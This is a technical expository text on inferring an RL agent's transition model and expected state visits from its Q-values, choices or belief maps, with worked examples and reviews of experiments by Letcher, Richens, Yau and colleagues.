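None of the policies ever goes from room 1 to room 2. Suppose that this action is unreliable, which has no effect on the table. Its Q-values for the three rewards are 0.6, 1.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the immediate reward (1 for the room 1 reward, otherwise 0) and dividing by 0.5 gives targets of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2. The probabilities of ending up in each room must satisfy

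2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1.2

p₀ + 2p₁ = 0.8

p₀ + 2p₂ = 1.2

and the only solution is p₀ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.5. An observer with only the reward for room 0 would have the first equation and the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Together these give p₀ = 0.2, but not how the other 0.8 divides between rooms 1 and 2.

In general, the equations have a unique solution if V has rank |S|, which requires at least |S| rewards. Letcher and colleagues say that a set of rewards spans the state space if the table of rewards has rank |S|, as the table of all |S| indicator rewards does. If the agent follows the same policy for every reward, a spanning set gives V rank |S|, because each row of V is one reward multiplied by the same invertible matrix. If the policy depends on the reward, each row has its own matrix, and V can have a lower rank even if the rewards span the state space. In the three-room example,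 this happens at γ = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

Such failures are rare. V has rank |S| unless the determinant of VᵀV is zero, and this determinant is a polynomial in the rewards. Some choice of rewards turns the first |S| rows of V into the identity matrix, so the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, and the set of rewards that make it zero has zero volume. For fixed policies and spanning rewards, a similar argument shows that V has rank below |S| for at most 2|S|(|S| − 1) discount factors.

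Letcher and colleagues also prove that, for given spanning rewards and a given γ, value functions reveal the dynamics and the visits for almost every policy. Deterministic policies have zero volume among all policies, so they could all be exceptions. For optimal policies, they prove that the result holds for almost every transition kernel and for all but finitely many discount factors.

Full rank is sufficient for recovering p but not always necessary. When the rank drops in the three-room example, the only changes to p that leave all the targets unchanged are multiples of (1, −0.707, −0.707). These entries don't sum to zero, so any such change would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. An observer who requires them to sum to 1 can therefore still recover p.

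When V is close to losing rank, small errors in the Q-values can cause large errors in the probabilities. For targets with total error at most ε, Letcher and colleagues bound the total error in p by ‖V⁺‖₁(1 + γm)ε, where ‖V⁺‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute entries in any column of V⁺. In the three-room example, ‖V⁺‖₁ is 2 at γ = 0.5 but 36 at γ = 0.7. At γ = 0.7, an error of 0.01 in one target can change the recovered probabilities by 0.36 in total, even if the table V is exact. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 removes most of this sensitivity in the example. If the agent uses one policy for all the indicator rewards, the bound is at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε) for ε below 1/2, however many states there are.

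Fewer rewards are enough when each action has only a few possible next states, as when a robot can move only to nearby positions. Suppose each action has at most N possible next states. If the observer knows which states they are, N − 1 generic rewards suffice, because the probabilities must sum to 1, which gives one more equation. If the observer doesn't know, 2N − 1 generic rewards suffice, because two candidate distributions can differ in at most 2N states, and the rewards and the sum together give the 2N equations needed to rule out any difference. On a grid where the agent may end up in its own cell or any of the four next to it, N is 5, so 4 rewards suffice if the layout is known and 9 if it is unknown.

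With a single reward, even three possible next states can be too many. In the construction described earlier, where the agent never leaves A, B or C, the Q-values for every policy and discount factor stay the same if the probabilities of reaching these states change by a small multiple of

(r_B − r_C, r_C − r_A, r_A − r_B)

These entries sum to zero, and their products with the three rewards also sum to zero. If all three rewards are equal, any small shift among the three states works.

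All of this assumes Q-values that are at least close to correct. However, Letcher and colleagues also prove that almost any table of Q-values for at least |S| rewards, even one taken during training, has a unique best-fitting model. This model may contain negative "probabilities" and may be very different from the environment's dynamics.

In continuous spaces, the rewards usually have to cover the space. For deterministic environments, Letcher and colleagues consider goal regions that are balls of a fixed radius, with episodes that end on arrival. If the centres cover the state space and a margin of one radius around it, the Q-functions identify the dynamics, because for any two states, some ball contains one but not the other. The state inside has value 1, while the state outside is at least one step away and has value at most γ. For stochastic continuous environments, their theorems apply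 only to agents that use the same policy for every goal.

### Tests on trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested their methods on agents that used neural networks to learn Q-functions for several goals. They trained agents in three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They extracted a model from each agent, planned policies inside the model for two tasks that were not among the training goals, and ran those policies in the real environment.

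| Version | Effect of an action | Training goals | Return on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves one cell in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Moves in the chosen direction half the time, otherwise 90° to either side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

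The result in the deterministic version depended on random noise that the researchers added to every cell's reward. With a plain goal reward, equally distant cells would have had equal values. The result in the windy version depended on telling the solver that the agent could only stay in its cell or move to one of the four next to it. This left five unknown probabilities for each action, which four generic rewards are enough to determine.

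The solver for the teleporting version had no such information, and the general theorem would require 68 rewards. But most actions in this version have only one outcome, and the teleporting cells have 16. For 16 outcomes, the theorem for few next states requires 15 rewards if the observer knows which 16 cells are possible and 31 otherwise. Success with 20 goals is therefore less surprising than the figure of 68 suggests.

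Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to bring its fingertip to one of four positions. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. This is probably because P-learning compares values only one step apart. Training makes these values roughly consistent with each other, but small inconsistencies can accumulate into errors up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large, or 100 times at the γ of 0.99 used here.

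Part of the accuracy may also come from the form of the model, which predicts a change and adds it to the current state. Before any fitting, the predicted change is close to zero, which is already a reasonable guess for short time steps.

The planning tests are better evidence, because planning requires the model to capture the effects of actions. Policies planned inside the model were close to optimal at reaching a fingertip position twice as far out as the training goals, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of angular velocities. Although the training rewards depended only on position, Q-values for position goals still carry information about velocity, because the arm's velocity affects where it goes next. The training also used hindsight experience replay, which relabels past experience with other goals, such as those the agent happened to reach. The network may therefore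 have learned from more than the four listed goals, although the extraction used only those four.

Agents with higher returns also yielded more accurate models. Across 42 network sizes, with ten training runs each, the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98. However, all the agents were trained on the same task, and a larger network could improve both return and model accuracy without one depending on the other.

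In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other (an error of 0.00017) than to the true dynamics (0.0072). Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the shared error could also come from the extraction, which used the same type of network and the same training settings for both agents.

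The work does not include tests of P-learning in very large finite environments. It also does not cover agents that see only part of the state or agents that don't learn Q-values.

### From the dynamics to the visits

Once the observer has a model, the matrix inverse gives the expected visits under any policy. In the three-room example, suppose the agent takes the unreliable action in room 1 and then follows the policy for room 2. It makes 0.1 discounted visits to room 0, 1.3 to room 1 (including the starting visit) and 0.6 to room 2, for a total of 2. The agent's Q-values for the three indicator rewards were 0.6, 1.4 and 0.6. Only the last matches the visits above, because the others are visits under the policies for rooms 0 and 1.

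Errors in the model can grow considerably in this step. Let P̂ be the recovered kernel and M̂ the visits computed from it, for the same policy. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that

M̂ − M = γ M̂ (P̂_π − P_π) M

Suppose that, for every state-action pair, the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most e. The same is then true of each row of P̂_π − P_π. If P̂ is a genuine transition kernel, each row of M̂ and of M sums to 1/(1 − γ). The total error in any row of visits is therefore at most

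γe / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a total of 10 visits. At γ = 0.99 with the same e, it is 99 out of 100, which is almost useless as a guarantee.

The actual error can come close to this. Suppose the agent stays in one state forever, but the model gives it a 0.005 chance at each step of entering a trap it never leaves. The errors in the probabilities add up to 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the true figures are 100 visits to the state and none to the trap, while the model gives about 67 and 33. The total error is about 66 visits.

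Column matching avoids this problem in a finite deterministic environment, because it recovers the kernel exactly when the errors are below the threshold. The Reacher figure of 0.00012 is not a valid input to the formula, because it measures squared distances between predicted and actual next states rather than errors in probabilities.

If the Q-functions are all for the same policy, the observer can also recover the visits without a model of the dynamics. For |S| rewards on states that span all such rewards, a state-action pair's Q-values equal the table of rewards multiplied by the pair's list of expected state visits, so inverting the table gives the visits. With indicator rewards, the Q-values are already the visits. There is then no division by (1 − γ)², although errors in the Q-values still cause errors in the visits.

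### Visits from small changes in the reward

We can also find the visits by changing the reward and measuring how the Q-values change. For a fixed policy, Q = M r, so raising the reward at a pair y by h raises Q(x) by h M(x, y). In the three-state chain, raising the reward in the hallway from 0 to 0.1 raises Q(S, go) from 8.1 to 8.19. Dividing the increase of 0.09 by 0.1 gives 0.9 visits to the hallway, which we could not have found from the original Q-function alone.

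For an agent that always learns an optimal policy, a change in the reward may also change the policy. The optimal Q-value of a pair x is the largest value of (M_π r)(x) over the finitely many deterministic policies π. As the reward varies, it therefore follows one straight line after another, with a kink wherever the best policy changes in a way that affects the visits. Where the optimal policy π* is unique, a small enough change in the reward leaves it optimal, and so

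∂Q*(x)/∂r(y) = M_π*(x, y)

The entries of M lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so changing one reward by h changes any advantage under π* by at most h/(1 − γ). π* stays optimal if h is less than (1 − γ) times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state.

At a tie, raising and lowering a reward can give different slopes. In the earlier example, the agent starts in u and can earn a reward of 2 through either s₁ or s₂. Raising the reward on the s₁ route by h raises the Q-value from 1.62 to 0.81 × (2 + h), a slope of 0.81. Lowering it leaves the Q-value unchanged because the agent can go through s₂ instead, so the slope is 0. These slopes are the largest and smallest discounted visit counts for s₁ among optimal policies starting from u.

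This method doesn't require the dynamics, but the agent must learn a new Q-function for every pair whose visits the observer wants to know. The method also requires very accurate Q-values. If each Q-value can be wrong by ε, the estimated number of visits can be wrong by 2ε/h. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest gap of 0.1 between actions, h must be below 0.001 to guarantee that the policy stays the same. An error of 0.001 in the Q-values could then shift the estimate by 2 visits or more.

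### Recovering the dynamics from choices alone

Some agents have no Q-values to inspect, and an observer may see only an agent's actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent still determine an approximate transition kernel. They consider finite environments in which the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals that combine steps such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", in sequence or as alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

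Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible ways of achieving a goal. A competent agent tends to choose the one that is more likely to succeed, so its first action shows which probability is higher. By repeating this with different goals, the observer can estimate each transition probability P. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

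√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires a depth of 201 for an optimal agent and 401 for an agent that succeeds only half as often.

This requires far more of the agent than the methods based on Q-values do. According to Letcher and colleagues, the number of goals at which such an agent must be competent is the depth times |S|²|A|. In FourRooms, with 68 cells, four actions and a depth of 201, this is about 3.7 million goals, compared with 68 spanning rewards.

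The difference between what values and choices reveal is greatest for an agent that cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent provide no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Its values would give those probabilities directly, because if the reward is 1 for arriving in s′ and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for taking action a in state s is P(s′ | s, a).

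An agent's choices give poor estimates of long-run visits unless the agent is close to optimal. At γ = 0.99, e must be about 0.0001 to guarantee a total error of at most 1 visit out of 100. For transitions with two equally likely outcomes, the general formula gives an e this small only at a depth of about 200 million. The error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n, for agents that almost never fall short of the best possible success rate. For deterministic transitions, P(1 − P) is zero, so the formula gives no error at any depth above 1.

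## Learning a map of expected visits alongside the Q-values

The methods so far work backwards from Q-functions that an agent has already learned. Yau and colleagues instead record the expected visits during training. Like the matrix M, their belief map H has one row for each state-action pair, and each row has one entry for every pair the agent might visit. Whenever the learner updates Q(s, a), it also updates the row H(s, a), using the same step size and observed transition. The Q-values never depend on H, so the agent learns the same Q-values as it would without the map.

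### The update rules

For Q-learning, let m be the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The two updates are

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, m) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s′, m) − H(s, a) ]

The first line is the usual Q-learning update, with the maximum written as Q(s′, m). In the second, 1₍s,a₎ is a row with a 1 at (s, a) and 0 elsewhere. The H-update adds one visit to the discounted visits of the next pair, just as the Q-update adds the reward just received to the discounted value of that pair. If s′ ends the episode, the terms with γ are zero in both lines.

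Yau and colleagues define H for deterministic environments, but the update also works when transitions are random. Each update moves the row a fraction α towards the visits that follow from one observed next state, so over many updates the row averages over the possible next states.

Monte Carlo control, another way of learning Q-values, waits until the episode ends and uses the rewards that actually followed. If the agent visited the pairs x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, starting from the pair whose value is to change, and received the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the updates are

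Q(x₀) ← Q(x₀) + α [ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … − Q(x₀) ]

H(x₀) ← H(x₀) + α [ 1₍x₀₎ + γ 1₍x₁₎ + γ² 1₍x₂₎ + … − H(x₀) ]

In the published formula for H, the powers of γ appear to be counted from the start of the episode instead of from x₀. This must be a misprint, because a map computed that way would not match the Q-values. It makes no difference in the Monte Carlo experiments, which all use γ = 1.

The third variant deals with a known bias of Q-learning. The maximum tends to pick actions whose values the learner has overestimated, so Q-learning overestimates returns. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two tables, Q^A and Q^B, and choosing at random which one to update. One table picks the next action and the other supplies its value. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘What Did You Think Would Happen?’*, give each table its own belief map. When the learner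 updates table A, m is the best action in s′ according to Q^A, and

Q^A(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q^A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q^B(s′, m) ]

H^A(s, a) ← (1 − α) H^A(s, a) + α [ 1₍s,a₎ + γ H^B(s′, m) ]

The updates for table B swap the two letters.

### Four updates by hand

In the three-state chain, the agent goes from S through a hallway to the goal G, where it stays and earns 1 per step. (H now stands for the belief map, so the hallway's name appears in full here.) Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and start both tables at zero. Suppose the agent has walked to the goal once and the learner replays the steps from last to first, then replays the step at the goal again. Each line of the table shows the Q-value and the row of H that the update changes:

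| Update | Pair | New Q-value | Visits to (S, go) | Visits to (hallway, go) | Visits to (G, stay) | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (G, stay) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (hallway, go) | 0.225 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.725 |
| 3 | (S, go) | 0.101 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.101 | 0.826 |
| 4 | (G, stay) | 0.975 | 0 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

In update 3, the old row for (S, go) is all zeros, so the new row is half of one visit to (S, go) plus 0.45 (half of 0.9) times the hallway's row. Its entries are 0.5, 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and 0.45 × 0.225 = 0.101. The new Q-value is also 0.45 × 0.225 = 0.101. The only reward is at the goal, so in every line the Q-value equals the number of visits to (G, stay).

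After update 4, the hallway's row still has 0.225 visits to the goal, which the learner computed when the goal's own row contained only 0.5. The true number is 9. The hallway's Q-value of 0.225 is out of date in the same way, so the map still accounts for it.

### The consistency theorem

Consistency means that, for every pair x,

Σ_y H(x, y) R(y) = Q(x)

where R(y) is the reward for the pair y. Theorem 2 in Yau and colleagues states that if H and Q both start at zero, they are consistent after every update, and not only once learning has finished.

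The proof is by induction on the number of updates. At the start, both sides are zero. Now suppose the equation holds for every pair before an update at (s, a). The new row is

(1 − α) H(s, a) + α [ 1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s′, m) ]

with the old rows on the right. Multiply each entry by its reward and add up. By assumption, the row H(s, a) gives the old Q(s, a), and the row H(s′, m) gives Q(s′, m). The indicator gives R(s, a), so the sum is

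(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ Q(s′, m) ]

which is exactly the new Q-value. No other row changes, so the equation still holds for every pair. (The printed proof loses the γ in one line, but the argument does not depend on the slip.)

For Monte Carlo control, multiplying the discounted indicators by the rewards gives the discounted return, and the rest of the proof is the same. For double Q-learning, the induction assumes that both maps match their Q-tables, so multiplying the row from H^B by the rewards gives the value from Q^B.

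The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the theorem holds for any sequence of transitions, including a biased sample or one with states so coarse that the Markov property fails. Consistency is therefore no evidence that the visits are realistic.

### The conditions

Starting at zero matters because some learners deliberately start with high Q-values to encourage exploration. Suppose Q(G, stay) in the chain starts at 10, which happens to be the correct value, while H starts at zero. Each update leaves the Q-value at 10, but after 14 updates the map still contains only about 5.1 visits to the goal. In general, the gap D between the Q-value and the value computed from the map follows

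D(s, a) ← (1 − α) D(s, a) + α γ D(s′, m)

which is a Q-learning update with no reward. With γ below 1, the gap shrinks to zero if the learner keeps updating every pair. Yau and colleagues likewise say that a randomly initialised map will be inconsistent at first but will converge to the true visits. Zero is the simplest safe starting point, but any consistent pair of tables would do.

The two tables must also use the same step sizes and the same transitions in the same order. If H used α = 0.4 while Q used 0.5, the first update in the chain would give 0.4 visits but a Q-value of 0.5. The learner should pick m before changing the Q-value. Otherwise, when an action leaves the agent in the same state, the Q-update could change which action is best, and H would use the row for a different action than the Q-update used.

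In double Q-learning, two actions that tie in Q^A can have different values in Q^B, so the Q-value and map updates must use the same action. In ordinary Q-learning, tied actions have the same Q-value, so any of them keeps the map consistent with the Q-values, but the choice affects which visits go into the map. In the earlier example, where s₁ and s₂ offer equally good routes from u, a rule that always picks the action leading to s₁ puts all 0.81 visits there. If the rule picks at random, the split between s₁ and s₂ keeps changing, and with α = 0.5 the latest update determines half of the row.

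The Q-learning update uses only the maximum value and does not select between the two routes, so the split in the map comes from the map's own tie-breaking rule. H avoids the ambiguity of Theorem 1 by recording one of the possible answers. The split reflects a preference of the agent only if the agent uses the same rule when it acts.

The last condition is that the reward is a fixed function of the state-action pair. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. The Q-value is 0.25 after a reward of 1 and then 0, but 0.5 if the rewards come in the opposite order. The map has 0.75 visits to the pair in both cases, so no single number R(s, a) can produce both Q-values.

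Blackjack has this problem. When the player stops drawing cards ("sticks"), the result depends on the dealer's hidden cards. Yau and colleagues add four states to the game: hit and bust, stuck and won, stuck and drew, and stuck and lost. The reward then depends on the final state, which moves the randomness from the reward to the transition, where it does no harm. The extra step would normally multiply the reward by γ, but γ is 1 in their experiments.

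The same trick works for any random reward with only a few possible values. If the reward can take many values, the designer would have to add many extra states or group the values, and grouping makes consistency only approximate.

### What consistency leaves undetermined

Requiring H to be consistent with the Q-values gives one equation for each row of H. This is the same equation, Q = M r, that left most of M undetermined when only the Q-values were known. If only one state-action pair has a reward, the equation determines only one entry in each row.

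We can build a consistent map from a finished Q-table without any training records. In the chain, we can put Q(x) in the column for (G, stay) and zeros everywhere else. Every row multiplied by the rewards then gives the right Q-value, and this remains true if we rebuild the map after each update. But according to this map, the agent gets from S to the goal without ever being in the hallway, or even in S. In general, for any pair y with a non-zero reward, setting H(x, y) = Q(x)/R(y) and all other entries to zero gives a consistent map with no information about the route.

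What makes the real map informative is that its updates work for every reward at once. Pick any other reward R′, start a second table Q′ at zero, and update it with

Q′(s, a) ← Q′(s, a) + α [ R′(s, a) + γ Q′(s′, m) − Q′(s, a) ]

using the same transitions as before and the same next actions m, still chosen by the original Q-table. The induction goes through unchanged, so H multiplied by R′ always equals Q′. Taking R′ to be 1 at a single pair y and 0 elsewhere gives the meaning of each entry: H(x, y) is the Q-value that x would have if the same updates had added up visits to y instead of rewards.

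We can check this by rerunning the first three updates above with an added reward of 2 in the hallway. The Q-values are then 0.5 at the goal, 0.5 × (2 + 0.45) = 1.225 in the hallway and 0.45 × 1.225 = 0.551 for going from S. The row of H for (S, go) gives the same value for going from S, 2 × 0.225 + 0.101 = 0.551, while the artificial map gives 0.101.

This property determines every entry of H, but only for a given history of updates and a given way of breaking ties. A researcher who receives a Q-table and a belief map without the training log can check that they are consistent, but can't tell from that check whether the map is a real record.

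The map doesn't have to be kept during training if a complete log is available. A training log with the transitions in order, the step sizes and the initial values is enough to rerun the updates to both the Q-values and the map later, when somebody wants an explanation.

### Visits under the greedy policy

During training, the agents in these experiments are ε-greedy: they take a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Like the Q-learning update, the H-update ignores this exploration and always uses m as the next action. The map therefore describes the greedy policy rather than the agent's behavior during training.

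Suppose an agent in the chain has finished learning but still chooses to wait in S 5% of the time. If it waits once, it makes about 1.05 discounted visits to (S, wait) on average, counting the first, because it sometimes waits again. The Q-learning map gives exactly 1. The Monte Carlo updates instead add up the pairs the agent actually visited, including those it reached through random actions. Yau and colleagues report little difference between the two methods in their experiments, which is plausible when exploration is rare. But the maps could differ a lot in an environment where one random action can end the episode.

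The greedy policy also changes during training. Each row's updates use the actions that looked best at the time, so a row that the learner has not updated recently may include visits under an earlier policy. The Q-value for that row is equally out of date, like the hallway's old value in the worked example.

### Too few visits early in training

The rows of H start at zero and only gradually reach the full total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the chain. After n updates at (G, stay), with α = 0.5, the total is

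10 (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

It takes 90 updates to reach 99% of the correct figure. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, it would take about 4,600.

Distant visits take longest to appear, so an early map can make a far-sighted agent look short-sighted. After update 3, the row for (S, go) has half of the correct visits to its own pair, a quarter of those to the hallway and about 1% of those to the goal. Scaling the row up to a total of 10 would not correct this, because the starting pair would have 61% of the visits instead of 10%, and the goal would have 12% instead of 81%.

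*Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) uses this effect to guide exploration. In its experiments, the norm of a state's successor representation, a measure of its overall size, grows during learning with the number of times the agent has visited the state. The method gives the agent a bonus of one divided by this norm to encourage it to visit states it has rarely seen. In a belief map, a low row total can likewise be a warning. If γ is below 1 and episodes don't end, a total well below 1/(1 − γ) means that the row is incomplete. If episodes do end, the correct total depends on their length, and a low total may only mean that the agent expects the episode to end soon.

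Long training does not remove all the error either, because a constant step size makes each row depend mostly on recent updates. When a blackjack player sticks, the entry for winning is a weighted average of past results. With α = 0.1, it is only about as precise as a plain average over the last 19 times the agent stuck with that hand. If the true chance of winning is one half, the entry typically differs from it by about 0.11, even after hundreds of thousands of games. A step size that decreases over time would remove this noise, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to changes in its policy.

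### Maps learned by neural networks

In large environments, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the Q-table with a neural network. Yau and colleagues train a second network to output the rows of H. They call it a deep belief network, although this name usually refers to an unrelated type of model. For each transition in a batch of stored experience, training reduces the squared size of

1₍s,a₎ + γ H⁻(s′, m) − H(s, a)

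where the Q-network picks m, and H⁻ is the output of an older copy of the belief network. (The published loss has the current state in place of s′, which must be another misprint, because the target would then never use the state that the action leads to.)

The consistency theorem no longer applies. Yau and colleagues explain that the networks start with random weights, so the first step of the induction fails. Starting both networks with outputs of zero would not restore the guarantee, because the inductive step also fails. An update to a network changes the outputs for many state-action pairs, whereas an update to a table changes only one row. The two networks have different shapes and weights, so these side effects don't match. The training also limits the size of the gradients and uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step according to past gradients, so scaling the rewards no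 longer changes the Q-values in proportion.

The guarantee would hold for a simpler approximation in which Q and H are both weighted sums of the same fixed features, all weights start at zero, and training uses plain gradient steps of equal size. Each update would again be linear in the reward, so the induction would hold. The map might still be inaccurate, because the features might be unable to represent the visits.

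Consistency can also fail because of what the networks take as input or produce as output. In the cartpole experiment described below, the Q-network receives four continuous numbers, while the belief network receives only the group, out of 162, that those numbers fall into. Two situations in the same group can have different Q-values but always have the same row of H. In the taxi experiment, the belief network outputs expected visits to each state without separating them by action, although the rewards depend on the action. Even a perfect network of this kind could not reproduce the Q-values through the consistency equation.

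### Blackjack

Yau and colleagues tested the method on three environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems. One was a version of blackjack with an infinite supply of cards and two actions, hit (take a card) and stick. They trained the tabular agent for 500,000 episodes with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, reducing ε from 1 to 0.05.

In one example, the player's cards add up to 10 while the dealer shows a 7. The map for sticking has one visit to the current hand, followed by the final results. The map for hitting spreads over higher sums, with a second peak at 20. This peak is expected because tens, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so drawing any of them brings the sum to 20. The map also shows that the agent plans to keep hitting until its sum is high.

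The supplement shows that the belief map and the rewards for the added final states reproduce the Q-table. This is a weaker test than it may seem. In the standard game, as the Farama Foundation, which maintains the successor to Gym, documents it, the player earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, all at the end. The consistency equation is therefore

Q = (visits to "won") − (visits to "lost") − (visits to "bust")

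Visits to other hands don't affect the Q-values, so the Q-table would still be correct if the peak at 20 were in the wrong place. Even the final results are not fully determined by the Q-values. If the agent sticks, a value of −0.3 could come from 0.3 wins, 0.1 draws and 0.6 losses, or from 0.2 wins, 0.3 draws and 0.5 losses.

### Cartpole

In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. For the tabular agent, Yau and colleagues divided these into 3, 3, 6 and 3 ranges, which makes 162 states. They trained the agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 until it was reasonably stable, in episodes of at most 200 steps.

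The belief map covered more states than a simulation of the agent from the same starting point. Yau and colleagues suggest this is because cartpole is deterministic but chaotic. A simulation from one exact position always follows the same path, but the agent observes only which group its position belongs to, and positions in the same group can lead to very different futures. The row of H averages over all the positions from which the agent updated it. The map probably also contains traces of earlier policies, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

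For cartpole, the supplement reports that the original Q-table and the one computed from the map agree except for floating-point errors, both for Q-learning and for Monte Carlo control. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly checks that the code is correct. Yau and colleagues do not give the reward, but it is usually 1 for every step the pole stays up. With that reward, the check compares the Q-value with the total number of visits in the row and does not test how the visits are divided among the states, so it would miss an error that swapped two states throughout the map.

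The deep version produced blurrier maps. A reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper asked what the blur meant, and whether one could conclude anything from the maps except that the agent was doing something reasonable. The blur could reflect real uncertainty about the future or errors in the belief network. The paper doesn't report how far the deep maps are from being consistent with the Q-values, which would be easy to compute and would help detect such errors.

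### Taxi

The taxi environment is a 5 × 5 grid with walls, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. It has 500 states and deterministic moves, according to the Farama Foundation's *Taxi* documentation. The reward is 20 for a correct delivery, which ends the episode, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger, and −1 for every other step. The tabular agent used α = 0.4, and the deep agent trained for 100,000 episodes.

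Yau and colleagues drew the maps at successive points of a journey, using one colour for visits before the pick-up and another for visits after it. Early in the journey, the maps show several overlapping routes, including the trip to the passenger and the trip back. As the taxi nears the destination, the maps narrow to a single shortest path. Since the environment and the greedy policy are deterministic, the overlapping routes are probably equally short paths, and different updates broke the ties between them differently. If so, the maps show which routes are equally good, but the agent will follow only one of them.

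The main paper gives the discount factor for the tabular agent as 1, while the supplement gives it as 0.9. The published Q-values settle the question. If an agent takes k ordinary steps and then delivers the passenger, its return at γ = 0.9 is

−(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹) + 20 × 0.9ᵏ = 30 × 0.9ᵏ − 10

For k = 5, 3 and 13, this gives 7.7147, 11.87 and −2.3744. The paper reports exactly these Q-values for the best action at three points of the journey. At γ = 1, the values would have been 15, 17 and 7. Both documents state that the deep agent used γ = 1, and it does seem to have done so, because its reported best values of 14.99 and 17.93 are close to whole numbers.

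The discount affects the strength of the colour in the maps, which Yau and colleagues describe as the agent's confidence that it will visit a state. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent is certain to reach in ten moves has an entry of 0.35, the same as a state it has a 39% chance of reaching on the next move. A pale square may therefore mark a state that the agent is unlikely to visit or one that is many moves away. At γ = 1, distance has no such effect, so the tabular and deep maps are not directly comparable.

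The supplement describes the deep agent's taxi maps as noticeably fuzzier than the tabular ones but showing similar things. Because taxi is small and deterministic, one could calculate the correct visits for the greedy policy and measure each map's error, but the paper does not report this. Another reviewer wanted stronger evidence that the maps reflect what drives the agent, and suggested comparing them with an agent whose intentions are known in advance, or using what they show to change the agent's behaviour.

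## Successor representations, successor measures and goal-conditioned critics

The belief map holds the visits that went into an agent's Q-values, so it has to come from the training run or its log. To find out where the agent will go after training, we can learn the matrix M of expected visits under its final policy once training is over. This requires observed transitions but no rewards or Q-values. In a small environment, we can store M as a table. In a large one, we need a more compact representation, and we may not be able to read off the visits to each state from it.

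### The successor representation

Each column of M is the Q-function for an indicator reward, so a learner can find M by running ordinary temporal-difference learning for all the columns at once. Blier and colleagues credit this algorithm to Dayan. Suppose the agent goes from the pair x = (s, a) to the state s′, and let x′ be s′ together with an action drawn from the policy. Writing M(x) for the row of x, the update is

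M(x) ← M(x) + α [ 1₍x₎ + γ M(x′) − M(x) ]

The update for the belief map H has the same form, but its next action is the one with the highest current Q-value, so its target changes as the Q-values change. Because the policy behind M stays fixed, M can start from any values, and the learner can replay transitions in any order. M converges to the true expected visits if it is stored in a table, the step sizes shrink suitably, and every state-action pair keeps receiving updates.

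For a single reward, learning a table of M takes no less experience than learning the values directly. Blier and colleagues show that learning M in this way and multiplying it by a deterministic reward gives the same values. This is the fixed-policy version of Yau and colleagues' consistency theorem. The advantage of M is that the learner can start learning it before seeing any reward and can reuse it for every reward.

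The update extends known paths by one step at a time. If the learner knew P_π and applied M ← I + γP_πM repeatedly, starting from zero, then after n rounds M would contain the visits from the first n steps. At γ = 0.9, it takes 44 rounds to account for 99% of the visits. Blier and colleagues also study an update that joins known paths end to end:

M ← 2M − M² + γ M P_π M

This update starts from the identity matrix and doubles the length of the paths each round, so six rounds cover 64 steps. But it is more sensitive to noise and needs smaller step sizes when the learner has to estimate P_π from samples.

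A finished M also contains the transition probabilities, since P_π = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. The error in the recovered P_π is M⁻¹(M̂ − M)M̂⁻¹/γ, where M̂ is the learned matrix. The absolute entries in each row of M⁻¹ = I − γP_π add up to at most 1 + γ. If the errors in each row of M̂ add up to at most ε, and (1 + γ)ε is below 1, those in each row of P_π therefore add up to at most

(1 + γ)² ε / [ γ (1 − (1 + γ)ε) ]

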